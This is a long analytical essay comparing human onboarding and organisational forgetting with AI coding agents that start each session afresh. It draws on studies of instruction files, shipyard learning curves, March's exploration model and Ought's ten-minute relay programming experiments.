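Brooks gives the example of a project that should take three people four months, or twelve person-months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months, which leaves nine person-months. The manager then adds two people. If one of the experienced developers spends a month training them, only two people work on the product that month, and seven person-months remain for the team of five. If nothing else changed, they would finish in another 1.4 months, for a total of 4.4 months, compared with five months for the original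 team. But the team also has to redivide the work and do more testing, and Brooks concludes that this uses up the gain. Coordination also becomes harder, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from three people to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten.

*How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014) derives a condition for when training pays for itself:

time left after training > teaching effort ÷ newcomers' effort per unit of time.

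In Brooks's example, the teacher loses one person-month of work and the two newcomers then contribute two per month, so they make up the loss in half a month. The person who proposed the condition could find no data on how much effort such training takes in practice.

Later research supports the claim about cost better than the claim about delay. Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999), quoted in Wikipedia's article *Brooks's law*, found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive, but delayed it only when some tasks had to wait for others. In the book's notes, Brooks cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of only 30% a year. If every worker were new each morning, a project could function only if they learned without taking up anyone else's time.

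Agents can come close to that, because reading a file interrupts no one. The teaching cost returns when they have to ask. If a colleague spends ten minutes answering an agent's questions in each of sixty sessions, that is ten hours, and some of those questions will be the same ones unless somebody writes down the answers. (Keeping the documents correct also takes someone's time, but one document can serve every session.)

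### What an agent can read and what it costs

A programming agent usually starts with an instruction file that the harness places in the context window. The most widely used format is AGENTS.md, a plain text file kept with the code, and Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. These files hold standing knowledge, such as how to run the tests or what style the code should follow. *Agent READMEs* (2025) explains that instruction files save developers from repeating the same rules in each session.

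The agent then searches the project and opens the files that seem relevant. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, describes several that load a folder's instructions only when the agent opens something in that folder. This saves space in the context window, but an agent that never opens the folder never sees a warning kept there.

Agents get up to speed quickly. In the runs without an instruction file that *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) measured, the median task took under 100 seconds. The average run used about 353,000 input tokens, but most of this was rereading: about 329,000 of the tokens were text the system had already processed and stored. The other 24,000 or so would fill about 60 pages. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning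 task, and that input tokens drive the cost. Rereading helps explain both findings.

Suppose an agent reads 500 pages of company documents, or 200,000 tokens, at the start of every session. Suppose also that new text costs $5 per million tokens and rereading stored text costs a tenth of that. The first reading would cost $1, and rereading the documents on each of 100 later turns would cost another $10, so sixty sessions would cost $660. A person reading two minutes per page would need about 17 hours, but would only have to read the documents once.

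Missing information is harder to obtain. Ng (2026), in *Building agents is trivial now, context is the next frontier*, describes an agent that reads entries in an issue tracker and finds a plausible repair in the code. The agent does not know why someone had disabled that code, so its repair would repeat an earlier outage. Ng works for Unblocked, which sells software for supplying such context, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. But the IBM newcomer with the intentional bug was in the same position until a colleague spoke to him.

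*Onboarding an Agent Like a Junior Engineer Is a Category Error* (2026) argues that companies should improve an agent's environment because the agent, unlike a junior engineer, never accumulates knowledge from bugs and reviews. An agent that keeps notes is an exception, but a junior engineer learns without anyone having to decide which lessons to write down.

### One onboarding or many

As an illustration, suppose the heat pump manufacturer can hire a person who needs three months to become fully productive, or use an agent that spends an eighth of every session reading. The person's output rises evenly from nothing to full over the three months, so the manufacturer loses a month and a half of work. Colleagues spend another half month teaching, which brings the total loss to two months.

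After T months, the person has contributed T − 2 months of useful work, after subtracting the time spent on teaching. The agent has contributed (1 − r)qT months, where r is the share of each session it spends reading and q is its productivity after reading, relative to a fully onboarded person's. If the documents contain everything the agent needs, q is 1. If it wastes or spoils a fifth of its work because some of the context is missing, q is 0.8.

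| Length of the job | Person | Agent, complete documents (q = 1) | Agent, incomplete documents (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 10.0 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| 24 months | 22.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 |
| 36 months | 34.0 | 31.5 | 25.2 |

With complete documents, the agent loses an eighth of a month's work every month, so it stays ahead for 16 months, until its losses reach the two months of work that the new person lost while getting up to speed. With incomplete documents, the agent works at 70% of full productivity, and the person overtakes it in less than seven months. In that case, halving the agent's reading time would raise its output to 75%, while halving the waste from missing context would raise it to about 79%.

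The example treats an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's, which favours the person because agents are often faster and cheaper. It also assumes that the person stops improving after three months. Zhou and Mockus's results contradict this assumption, which favours the agent, and more so on longer jobs.

### The context overhang argument

Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, argued in a 2025 comment on METR's time-horizon paper that agents would soon gain a great deal from better access to context. His argument has five claims:

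1. People gain a lot from onboarding when a task depends heavily on context. He bases this on METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers, from which he takes a factor of ten as a rough guide.
2. Models take in text much faster than people, but agents do not yet receive the chat threads, emails, plans and records of conversations that staff receive. Albanie calls this gap the "context overhang".
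3. Once agents have this information, they will gain at least most of the benefit that people gain from onboarding.
4. Many long and economically valuable tasks depend heavily on context.
5. METR's trend comes from tasks that need little context. It will therefore be too pessimistic once it extends to longer tasks, provided those tasks are representative of real work.

Albanie predicted that time horizons would jump above the trend and then rise more smoothly. They have since grown faster than the rate the paper reported, which was a doubling roughly every seven months. This is poor evidence for his explanation, because METR continued to rely largely on self-contained tasks, and a company's emails would be of little help with those.

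Onboarding helps, but a factor of ten probably overstates the benefit for long tasks. METR's contractors needed a roughly constant extra hour or so, which matters much less in a project of several months. Albanie acknowledges that METR's staff may be unusually able. Zhou and Mockus measured gains over three years that better support his claim, although some of those gains may come from practice.

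Models read faster than people. Albanie imagines one with knowledge of 100 code repositories, 1,000 issues, 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads. If an email averages 300 tokens and a thread 500, the emails and threads alone come to 53 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 53 times. The agent therefore has to search, which works best when the target is known in advance. An agent asked to fix a bug might search for its cause but not for a reason to leave it alone. Albanie also mentions training the model on this material, but expects that to come later.

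His claim that agents lack access to workplace information was more accurate in 2025 than it is now, because companies have since connected agents to issue trackers and other internal systems. He named two obstacles, information security and formats designed for people, and expected economic pressure to overcome them. Security is still a difficulty. Hermes, one of the agents in *Harness Engineering*, scans instruction files for hidden commands from attackers and blocks any file that seems to contain them.

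Much of the information may never have been written down. Albanie includes transcripts of face-to-face conversations, but a company has those only if it records them. In the IBM study, the detailed design that newcomers needed was often undocumented. They partly made up for this with code examples and old bug reports, which an agent can go through far more quickly.

The claim that reading can replace practice is the most doubtful part of the argument. The IBM newcomers said they learned more efficiently by experimenting with the code than by reading documentation or attending courses, partly because early explanations did not stick. An agent has less of this problem because the text stays in its context window while it works. But experimenting also reveals things that no document mentions, and an agent has to experiment to learn those too. It can often do so quickly by running the program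 and seeing what fails, but the next session needs a record of the result.

### Do instruction files help?

Tests of instruction files come closest to testing Albanie's prediction, because they compare the same agent with and without standing knowledge of a project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four programming agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with one generated by an AI agent. The study also tested generated files on 300 tasks from popular projects.

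Generated files lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points and raised costs by 23% on the lesser-known projects. On the popular ones, they lowered the success rate by 0.5 points and raised costs by 20%. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

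The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the higher cost. Project overviews, which agent developers recommend including, did not help the agents reach the files relevant to a task in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out generated files and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's other documents do not state.

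The experiment's design limits what we can learn from it about work context. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so the researchers had an AI agent write a detailed description and specification for every task in the new collection. Those descriptions may have supplied the context that a newcomer would have lacked. The researchers graded the results with automated tests, which code can still pass if it ignores a team's conventions. Languages and tools also matter, and all the projects used Python, which models know well from training.

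In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested coding agents on 17 tasks from three projects with no context file, with the full file in every session, and with a set of topic pages that the agent could consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no file and 56% with either form of context. OpenAI's Codex passed 59% with no file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the topic pages. The experiment was so small that, by Khatri's calculation, it would miss a 30-point difference about four times in ten.

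Khatri's examination of near misses is more informative. In one, an agent built the required optimisation but introduced an error. In another, the agent was supposed to make a program renew its login credentials before they expired, but instead made it retry after a failure. Khatri attributes these failures to a lack of skill, not of knowledge about the project. That seems right for the first, but a developer who knew how the team handled credentials might have avoided the second.

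One project's file did warn that the full set of tests took over twenty minutes, which newcomers usually learn by mistake. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, but the average fell to 2.4 with it, or 1.7 with the topic pages, and the work took about 24% less time. Khatri noticed this only after the main analysis, on five tasks, and found no such saving for Codex. It is still a plausible example of where these files are useful, because an agent could not tell from reading the code how slow the tests were.

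The evidence on running time and output is mixed too. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* found that the files cut median running time by 29% and median output by 17%, the opposite of what Gloaguen and colleagues found. The files' contents may explain some of the difference, since answers to an agent's questions save searching and instructions to run additional checks add work. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that Gloaguen and colleagues' results do not identify which kinds of instruction are harmful. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that common advice about length, such as staying under about 300 lines, had not come from controlled comparisons.

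Because agents follow these files closely, an outdated one can mislead them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can follow old instructions over the code, and offers a one-sentence fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of such files and maintaining them as carefully as software settings. In the worked example's terms, a bad file both increases r and lowers q.

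### How OpenAI organised a repository for agents

OpenAI has tried a more thorough approach than adding a file to an existing project. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an OpenAI post with the same title as the source-code study, describes how a small team built a software product over five months without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote all the code, tests and documentation while the engineers directed the work. The engineers estimate that this took about a tenth of the time they would have needed to write the code themselves.

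The team wanted all project knowledge to be in the repository. According to a summary on the AI Playbooks site, AGENTS.md has only about 100 lines and serves as a table of contents for a folder of documents on the architecture, design decisions, product requirements, current plans and other topics. An agent reads this short file in every session and opens the longer documents only when a task requires them, so its context window doesn't fill with irrelevant instructions.

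Lopopolo describes one project without a comparison group, and the time saving is the team's own estimate. The project still shows that agents starting afresh can contribute to a large product over several months if people organise the material for them, though it is unclear how much of the success came from the documents rather than the model, the automated checks or the engineers.

The team also began with an empty repository, so it could record decisions from the start. A company with a fifteen-year-old product would first have to recover the reasons for its former employees' decisions. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, observes that harnesses are an attempt to make a developer's experience explicit but can only go so far. OpenAI's agents also worked alongside engineers who knew the project and could add a missing document when an agent went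 wrong.

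## What an organisation keeps when its workers leave

Companies often lose staff, but few have to start from scratch when someone leaves. Researchers have measured how much knowledge companies lose, mostly in factories and shops, where output is easy to count. The same method can measure what an agent loses between sessions, and the results suggest which kinds of knowledge can remain after the people who acquired it have left.

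### Learning with forgetting

Producers usually get faster with practice. The learning curve describes this by letting the cost of a unit fall as a power of the number produced so far:

c = aQ^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, a is the number of hours the first unit takes, and b sets how fast the hours per unit fall. Every doubling of output multiplies the hours per unit by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.8, so if the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Argote and Epple (1990) reported that some organisations make remarkable gains while others learn little or nothing, and listed forgetting and employee turnover among the reasons.

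Cumulative output can only rise, so this formula counts a ship finished five years ago as the same amount of experience as one finished last week. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace Q with a stock of knowledge, K, that shrinks a little in every period before new experience adds to it:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is the output of the current period, and λ is the retention rate, a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nothing fades and K is cumulative output. If λ is below 1 and output stays at q per period, the stock consists of q from this period, λq from the last, λ²q from the one before, and so on, which adds up to q/(1 − λ). At that level the organisation forgets as much as it learns each period, so its costs stop falling.

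| Retention rate λ | Knowledge in the steady state | Unit cost (λ = 0 set to 100, b = 0.32) | Periods to reach 90% of the steady state | Knowledge left after 12 periods without output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q | 100 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 4q | 64 | 8 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 20q | 38 | 45 | 54% |

Small differences in retention matter most when it is already high. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increases the steady-state stock by a quarter, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 increases the stock by two thirds.

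### What λ = 0 means for an agent

A workforce with λ = 0 loses everything at the end of each period, as if everyone left and took the notes and tools with them. It can still produce and learn within a period, but its costs are the same in the tenth year as in the first. A shipyard with λ = 0 would have to rediscover how to weld every month. An agent that inherits nothing from earlier sessions is in much the same position, except that it keeps the general knowledge in its weights.

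How much this helps depends on whether general knowledge can stand in for local knowledge. If it can, and the weights are worth ten periods of experience, the stock is 11q at λ = 0 and 30q at λ = 0.95. The forgetful agent's costs are then about 38% higher than the other's, whereas without the weights they would be 2.6 times as high. If instead each kind of knowledge lowers costs by its own factor, good weights lower both agents' costs, but the forgetful agent's are still 2.6 times the other's. The surgeons who gained no measurable benefit from practice at other hospitals are evidence for the second case, at least in surgery.

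A retention rate also needs a stated time period. If a shipyard keeps 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next, it loses only about 1.4% per working day. An agent that runs in daily sessions and keeps no notes loses everything it learned about the project at the end of each day.

Agents that keep notes fit the formula less well, because they keep everything a session writes down and lose the rest at once, instead of losing a fixed percentage over time. If each session recorded a fifth of what it learned, and no note ever went missing or out of date, the sixtieth session would have its own experience plus a fifth of what the previous 59 learned, or about 13 sessions' worth in total. A workforce with λ = 0.95 would have 19 at that point, and one with λ = 0.75 would have 4. The agent would overtake the workforce with λ = 0.95 at session 96, because the agent's total keeps growing while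 the workforce's levels off. In practice, some notes do go out of date and a longer file takes longer to read, so the agent's advantage would be smaller.

### How fast companies forget

The best-studied case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that knowledge gained in production depreciated rapidly, and that cumulative output, the usual measure of experience, greatly overstated how long that knowledge lasted. César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, puts their estimate of the loss at 15 to 25% a month in a passage quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. This means 75 to 85% of the knowledge remained after each month (a λ between 0.75 and 0.85). At those rates, a yard that stopped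 building ships would have had between 3 and 14% of its knowledge left a year later.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the US National Archives to control for changes in the mix of ships each yard built. He found much lower rates of forgetting than the earlier estimates and concludes that they "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6% a month, which would leave a yard with 48 to 69% of its knowledge after a year. In a steady state, the earlier estimates imply that a yard's stock of knowledge equals four to seven months' output, while Thompson's imply at least seventeen months'.

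Studies of the same shipyards can reach such different answers because researchers can't observe knowledge directly. They infer forgetting when productivity is lower than past output would predict, but productivity can be low for other reasons. For example, a yard that moves some of its workers to an unfamiliar type of ship will seem to have forgotten something. Thompson had already raised a similar doubt about learning. His *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997) found that the impressive rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, was closely associated with added capital equipment and with lower quality, measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Thompson's estimates of forgetting are the more credible ones because they use better records and rule out at least one rival explanation.

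Forgetting is clearer in aircraft production. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist C. Lanier Benkard studied how much labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. The amount fell at first but rose after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its experience per month, or 39% per year. Experience with one version of the aircraft only partly carried over to the next.

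Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, found rapid forgetting in a much simpler business. They followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half, using weekly data from stores that belonged to the same chain but had ten different owners. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but that knowledge depreciated quickly. It spread only between stores with the same owner, presumably because the owners and managers who carried it visited only their own stores.

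An organisation can lose knowledge because workers leave or because their skills decay. Brachet and David studied ambulance companies and found that both effects were sizable, with turnover having twice the effect of skill decay. An agent's weights do not degrade with disuse, so only turnover has a counterpart in agents.

All of these organisations made the same product or provided the same service many times, whereas the heat pump manufacturer orders its Polish market study once. The formula can still describe that study if q counts findings, contacts and rejected ideas instead of finished units, but none of these researchers measured how quickly a project team loses them. The estimates show that even organisations with a stable workforce can lose several per cent of their knowledge each month, so a fair comparison for an agent is a person or team that also forgets.

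### What remains in the workplace

Argote and colleagues found that hiring and departures had no significant effect on productivity in the shipyards. If most of the yards' knowledge had been in the workers' heads, replacing workers should have lowered productivity more.

In *Organizational Memory* (1991), James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed the other places where an organisation can keep what it has learned. They include its culture, its procedures for turning inputs into outputs, the roles it assigns, and the physical layout of the workplace. It can also draw on outside archives, such as government records and the memories of former employees. At the heat pump manufacturer, the board's dislike of franchises is part of the culture, a template for market studies is a procedure, and the requirement that the finance director approve all sales estimates belongs to a role. A new analyst benefits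 from all of these without having met her predecessor.

Procedures can pass on a lesson even to people who don't know there was one. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organisations as learning by turning conclusions from their history into routines, which give newcomers the lessons but not the history behind them. If the company's template leaves out trade association figures, the next analyst avoids the error about warehouse stock without hearing of it. But if the association later starts to count sales to households, no one will know that the rule has lost its purpose, and the company will go on ignoring good data. A one-sentence reason recorded next to the rule would prevent this.

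Epple, Argote and Murphy (1995), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Micro Structure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, measured how much knowledge carried over when a manufacturing plant added a second shift. The new shift needed only weeks to reach a level of productivity that had taken the first shift many months. Like an agent inheriting the work product, it started with machines that others had already adjusted and work that others had already divided into sensible jobs. It could also ask the experienced shift in the same building, so the result does not show how well newcomers would do with the plant alone.

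Agents inherit something similar when they take over a program with automated tests. A test that fails when someone removes an odd-looking line preserves a lesson, much as an adjusted machine does. A market study has fewer such safeguards, because a spreadsheet doesn't flag a wrong figure. Agents that inherit only the work product should therefore do better in fields where the product itself helps prevent mistakes.

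### Knowing who knows what

Some knowledge belongs to a group rather than to any one member. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, who first studied this in couples, called it transactive memory. One partner might remember birthdays while the other remembers when the car needs servicing. Each knows what to ask the other, so together they remember more than either could alone.

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, tested the idea by teaching students to assemble a transistor radio. Some trained in groups of three and others alone. A week later everyone worked in a group of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. Those who had trained as a group stayed together, while the others joined people they had not trained with. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

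To find out why, the researchers rated videotapes of the groups for how far members specialised in remembering different parts of the task, how smoothly they worked together, and how much they trusted each other's knowledge of radios. These signs of transactive memory accounted for most of the benefit of group training. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field studies since then have consistently found better performance in groups with stronger transactive memory. In field studies, good performance may also strengthen transactive memory, since a team that does well has more reason to trust its members.

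Two follow-up experiments are even more relevant to agents. Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1996) trained people in groups, then reassigned them to new groups before the test. These people did no better than people who had trained alone, so the benefit of training together did not come from general practice in teamwork. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people alone, then gave them a written summary of how good each new teammate was at each part of the task. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together.

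The second result suggests that a short document can replace at least some transactive memory. Such a document is easy to write for three people building a radio. In a company, it would have to record who knows why the board rejected the last franchise, which distributor gives honest answers, and which of two spreadsheets the finance department trusts. It would also need updating whenever people changed jobs. Without such a directory, an agent may not know whom to ask, even if it has permission to message every employee.

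Colleagues need to know an agent's strengths and weaknesses, just as they do a human worker's. After three months with an analyst, they know that she is careful with statistics and poor at estimating installation costs, and they check her work accordingly. They can learn this about an agent too, because they remember its work after a session ends. But what they learn from one session applies to the next only if both have the same model, instructions and notes.

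### When turnover hurts

The best evidence that procedures can protect an organisation from turnover comes from retail. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) used 48 months of data from the US stores of a large chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. But turnover had a pronounced negative effect in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, and none in stores whose managers enforced them strictly.

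A good manager might both enforce procedures and train new staff well, which would make the procedures look more effective than they are. *Organizational Learning and Forgetting* (Rao and Argote, 2006) avoids this problem with a laboratory experiment in which the researchers decided which groups had a clear structure. Small groups made products over several periods, and only some of the groups had turnover. Turnover did less harm to groups with defined roles and procedures than to groups without them.

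Both studies concern work that people can specify in advance. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. The heat pump study involves known tasks such as collecting list prices from installers and formatting the report. Deciding in week six whom to interview next is a different kind of task, because no one could have written a procedure for it in week one.

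*Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (Carley, 1992) simulates harder tasks, in which an organisation faces a series of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for any one person to have all the information. People make decisions based on their own past experience, and those who leave take it with them. Teams generally learned faster and reached a higher level than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, especially when the problem did not divide into separate parts.

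Carley attributes the effect of turnover to where an organisation's memory lies. In her model, it lies both in individuals and in the advisory relationships between them. When a subordinate leaves a hierarchy, the manager still knows from experience how much weight to give advice from that position. In a similar arrangement for agents, a person or one long-running agent would direct many short-lived agents. This would protect against resets only as long as the one in charge was not reset. The result comes from a simulation with simple decision makers, so it is a reason to test this arrangement but only weak evidence that it works.

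The human studies may also overstate the harm from a reset. *How Costly Is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) found that retail sales teams lost productivity at four points around a colleague's departure. A reset involves no notice period, no vacant post and no search for a replacement. It is also predictable, so a harness can prompt every session to write a handover note shortly before it ends, whereas a company may get two weeks' warning of a departure or none.

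However, these studies observed workplaces where most people stayed, so the new shop assistant could ask the person at the next till. Evidence from moderate turnover is weak evidence about a workplace where everyone is new. Moderate turnover can even be useful. In *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a study of 30 divisions of one agency, performance on highly standardised tasks first rose with turnover and then fell.

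### March's case for newcomers

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, offers an explanation of how newcomers can help even when they know less than the people they replace. He simulates an organisation trying to form correct beliefs about a world of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Each of the organisation's 50 members has a belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or blank. The organisation also has an official set of beliefs, which March calls its code. The code is like a handbook, and it starts out blank.

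Two things happen in each period. Where a person disagrees with an entry in the handbook, that person adopts the entry with probability p₁. Meanwhile the handbook moves towards the people who are right about more facts than it is. If those people outvote its current entry by a margin of k, the entry changes with probability

1 − (1 − p₂)^k.

If p₂ is 0.5, for example, a margin of one changes the entry half the time and a margin of three changes it 87.5% of the time. No one in the model checks a belief against the world. The handbook improves because its entries are copied from people who happen to know more, including their mistakes, and people improve by copying the handbook.

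If membership is fixed, everyone eventually agrees with the handbook and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true. The final level of knowledge is highest when people adopt the handbook's beliefs slowly and the organisation revises the handbook quickly using what people know. Fast adoption helps individuals at first, because the handbook is more accurate than the average person. But only people who disagree with the handbook can contribute corrections, and fast adoption leaves few of them.

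March then lets each person leave with probability p₃ per period and replaces them with a newcomer who has random beliefs. This always lowers the average person's knowledge. Its effect on the handbook after 20 periods depends on how fast people adopt the handbook's beliefs (p₁). At p₁ = 0.1, more turnover makes the handbook worse, because people leave before they have learned much. At p₁ = 0.9, moderate turnover makes it better. Newcomers know less on average, but what they know is less likely to be in the handbook already, and occasionally they are right about something the handbook has wrong.

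Turnover matters more when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. With no turnover, the handbook improved for a while and then got steadily worse, until it was no more accurate than chance. Everyone had come to agree with it, so no one noticed when it became wrong. With 10% turnover, it stayed moderately accurate. An agent's notes can deteriorate in the same way if, in every session, the agent accepts what it wrote in the previous one. Agents tend to follow their instruction files closely, which corresponds to a high p₁, and a fresh view is most valuable when p₁ is high.

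Later versions of the model support the finding about turnover but complicate the one about slow learning. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* adds several features of real organisations and again finds that low turnover is beneficial and makes up for overly fast adoption. In *Organizational learning with forgetting*, where people also forget, faster learning from one another often increases the variety of beliefs, so slower learning is not always better. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) lets people learn directly from each other and adds tacit knowledge, which no handbook can contain. March's model leaves out tacit knowledge, so it understates what an organisation loses when people leave.

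March's model also makes good ideas easy to recognise. The organisation updates its handbook only from people who are more accurate than the handbook, even though it can't observe the facts. A real company has to work out whether a newcomer who disagrees with the handbook has noticed an error or misunderstood the business. An agent that finds a note to ignore the association's figures faces the same choice, and can easily choose wrongly if the note doesn't include the reason. The model also leaves out the effort of training newcomers, and its facts are independent of each other, whereas in long projects people often need to understand earlier facts to make sense of later ones.

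With total turnover (p₃ = 1), however, no one stays long enough to combine experience with the contents of the handbook. A newcomer with random beliefs is right about 10 facts out of 30 on average. Once the handbook is right about 18, it can improve only if someone is right about at least 19. By the binomial distribution, a group of 50 newcomers includes such a person in only about 4% of periods, so learning nearly stops with 40% of the facts still wrong or missing.

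The result changes if newcomers read the handbook before anyone asks for their opinion. If each newcomer first adopts the handbook's view on half of the points where they disagree with it, at least one of the 50 knows more than the handbook in about 75% of periods, because they combine much of its content with some beliefs of their own. In this simple setting, a workforce that is entirely new every period can keep improving a shared record, provided its members read the record but don't accept all of it. This is closer to the position of an agent that inherits notes than to that of an agent that inherits nothing.

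But March's newcomers are useful because they differ from one another, and successive sessions of one model have the same weights. If the model tends to trust trade association figures, all sixty sessions in the heat pump study will start with that tendency. Replacing one session with another therefore adds much less variety than replacing one analyst with another. A developer could add variety by using different models for some sessions or by instructing some sessions to question the notes.

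## What happens when people work in short relays

In a relay, each person works on the task for a short time, leaves the work and some notes for the next person, and doesn't come back. Unlike in a shop or a shipyard, nobody stays to answer a newcomer's questions. An agent that inherits files and notes works under much the same conditions, so relays of people give some idea of which tasks can be completed despite constant handovers.

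### Ten minutes per programmer

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed relay programming in 2017 as a game. A game master would email a hard puzzle to the first player, who had ten minutes to reply with the email the second player should receive. New players would continue in this way until someone found the answer. His example was a puzzle about cube numbers, on which he expected to make little progress in ten minutes but was 75% confident he could solve in five hours. He suggested keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might list three approaches, the next three players would each investigate one and summarise how promising it was, and the fifth would read the summaries and choose an approach.

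Shlegeris expected the slowdown to vary with the task and the length of each turn. He thought a relay could build the visible part of a web application in less than twice the usual time, since that work is often a series of obvious small steps. He doubted that any number of people like him could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute turns without translation tools. Two-week turns sounded much easier to him than ten-minute ones.

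The game grew out of a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, to build a capable AI system from many copies of a weaker one that imitates a person. Each copy would do only a little work, because it is easier to record what people do in ten minutes than in ten years. The proposal assumes that difficult thinking can be divided into very small pieces, which researchers call the factored cognition hypothesis. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that people can solve any cognitive task by splitting it into parts that each take about ten minutes and can be done without knowing what the whole task is. Someone working on one part of a physics problem, for example, need not know that it concerns physics.

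Ought, a research lab that studied how machine learning could support reasoning, ran a relay programming game from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of maths problems that people solve by writing programs. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and each had ten minutes before the next player took over. A relay ended when the website accepted an answer. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

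That is an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, but the players spread their time unevenly. About 15 puzzles had fewer than five sessions each, which leaves an average of roughly an hour and a half for each of the other 25. That is about as long as a single programmer would have needed for the hardest of these 25, but the players still left most of them unsolved. Four of the relays show how much they varied.

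| Puzzle | Sessions | Longest possible working time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 min | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 h 10 min | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 h 10 min | Answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 h 50 min | Unsolved |

In the puzzle Pandigital Step Numbers, players had to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program kept track of which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as unused. The error was still there when the 41st player finished. To find it, a player had to understand the puzzle and a fairly large program, then test the program, all within ten minutes. A newcomer had no reason to suspect that line more than any other.

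One participant later described opening some puzzles and finding ten pages of notes on everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the full ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when a predecessor had left a specific task. On one puzzle, someone had worked out that the program needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and the participant could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

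Players coped by labeling their notes and crossing out dead ends so that later players knew what to skip, and some spent their whole turn tidying the document. Ought recommends using part of each session to prepare the next one, writing tests for each part of the solution, and keeping a list of good next steps.

The organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on puzzles of this kind. They had not rigorously compared relays with people working alone, and players might have improved with practice. Ought also noted that some participants could not have solved these puzzles even without the relay, so it is hard to know which failures the handovers caused.

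In separate experiments, Ought had participants split reading-comprehension questions into trees of smaller questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The time limit made people frantic, and the organisers came to prefer limiting how much text a participant could read and write. A language model's context window similarly limits how much text the model can read and write.

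### How reading crowds out work

Suppose a session lasts T minutes, and a player spends r minutes reading in and h minutes writing up. The share of the session left for useful work is

(T − r − h)/T.

A puzzle that needs W minutes of useful work then takes WT/(T − r − h) minutes in total. With ten-minute sessions and one minute of writing, an hour of useful work takes the following times.

| Reading time r | Useful share | Total time |
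|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 80% | 1 h 15 min |
| 4 min | 50% | 2 h |
| 7 min | 20% | 5 h |
| 8 min | 10% | 10 h |
| 9 min | 0% | never finished |

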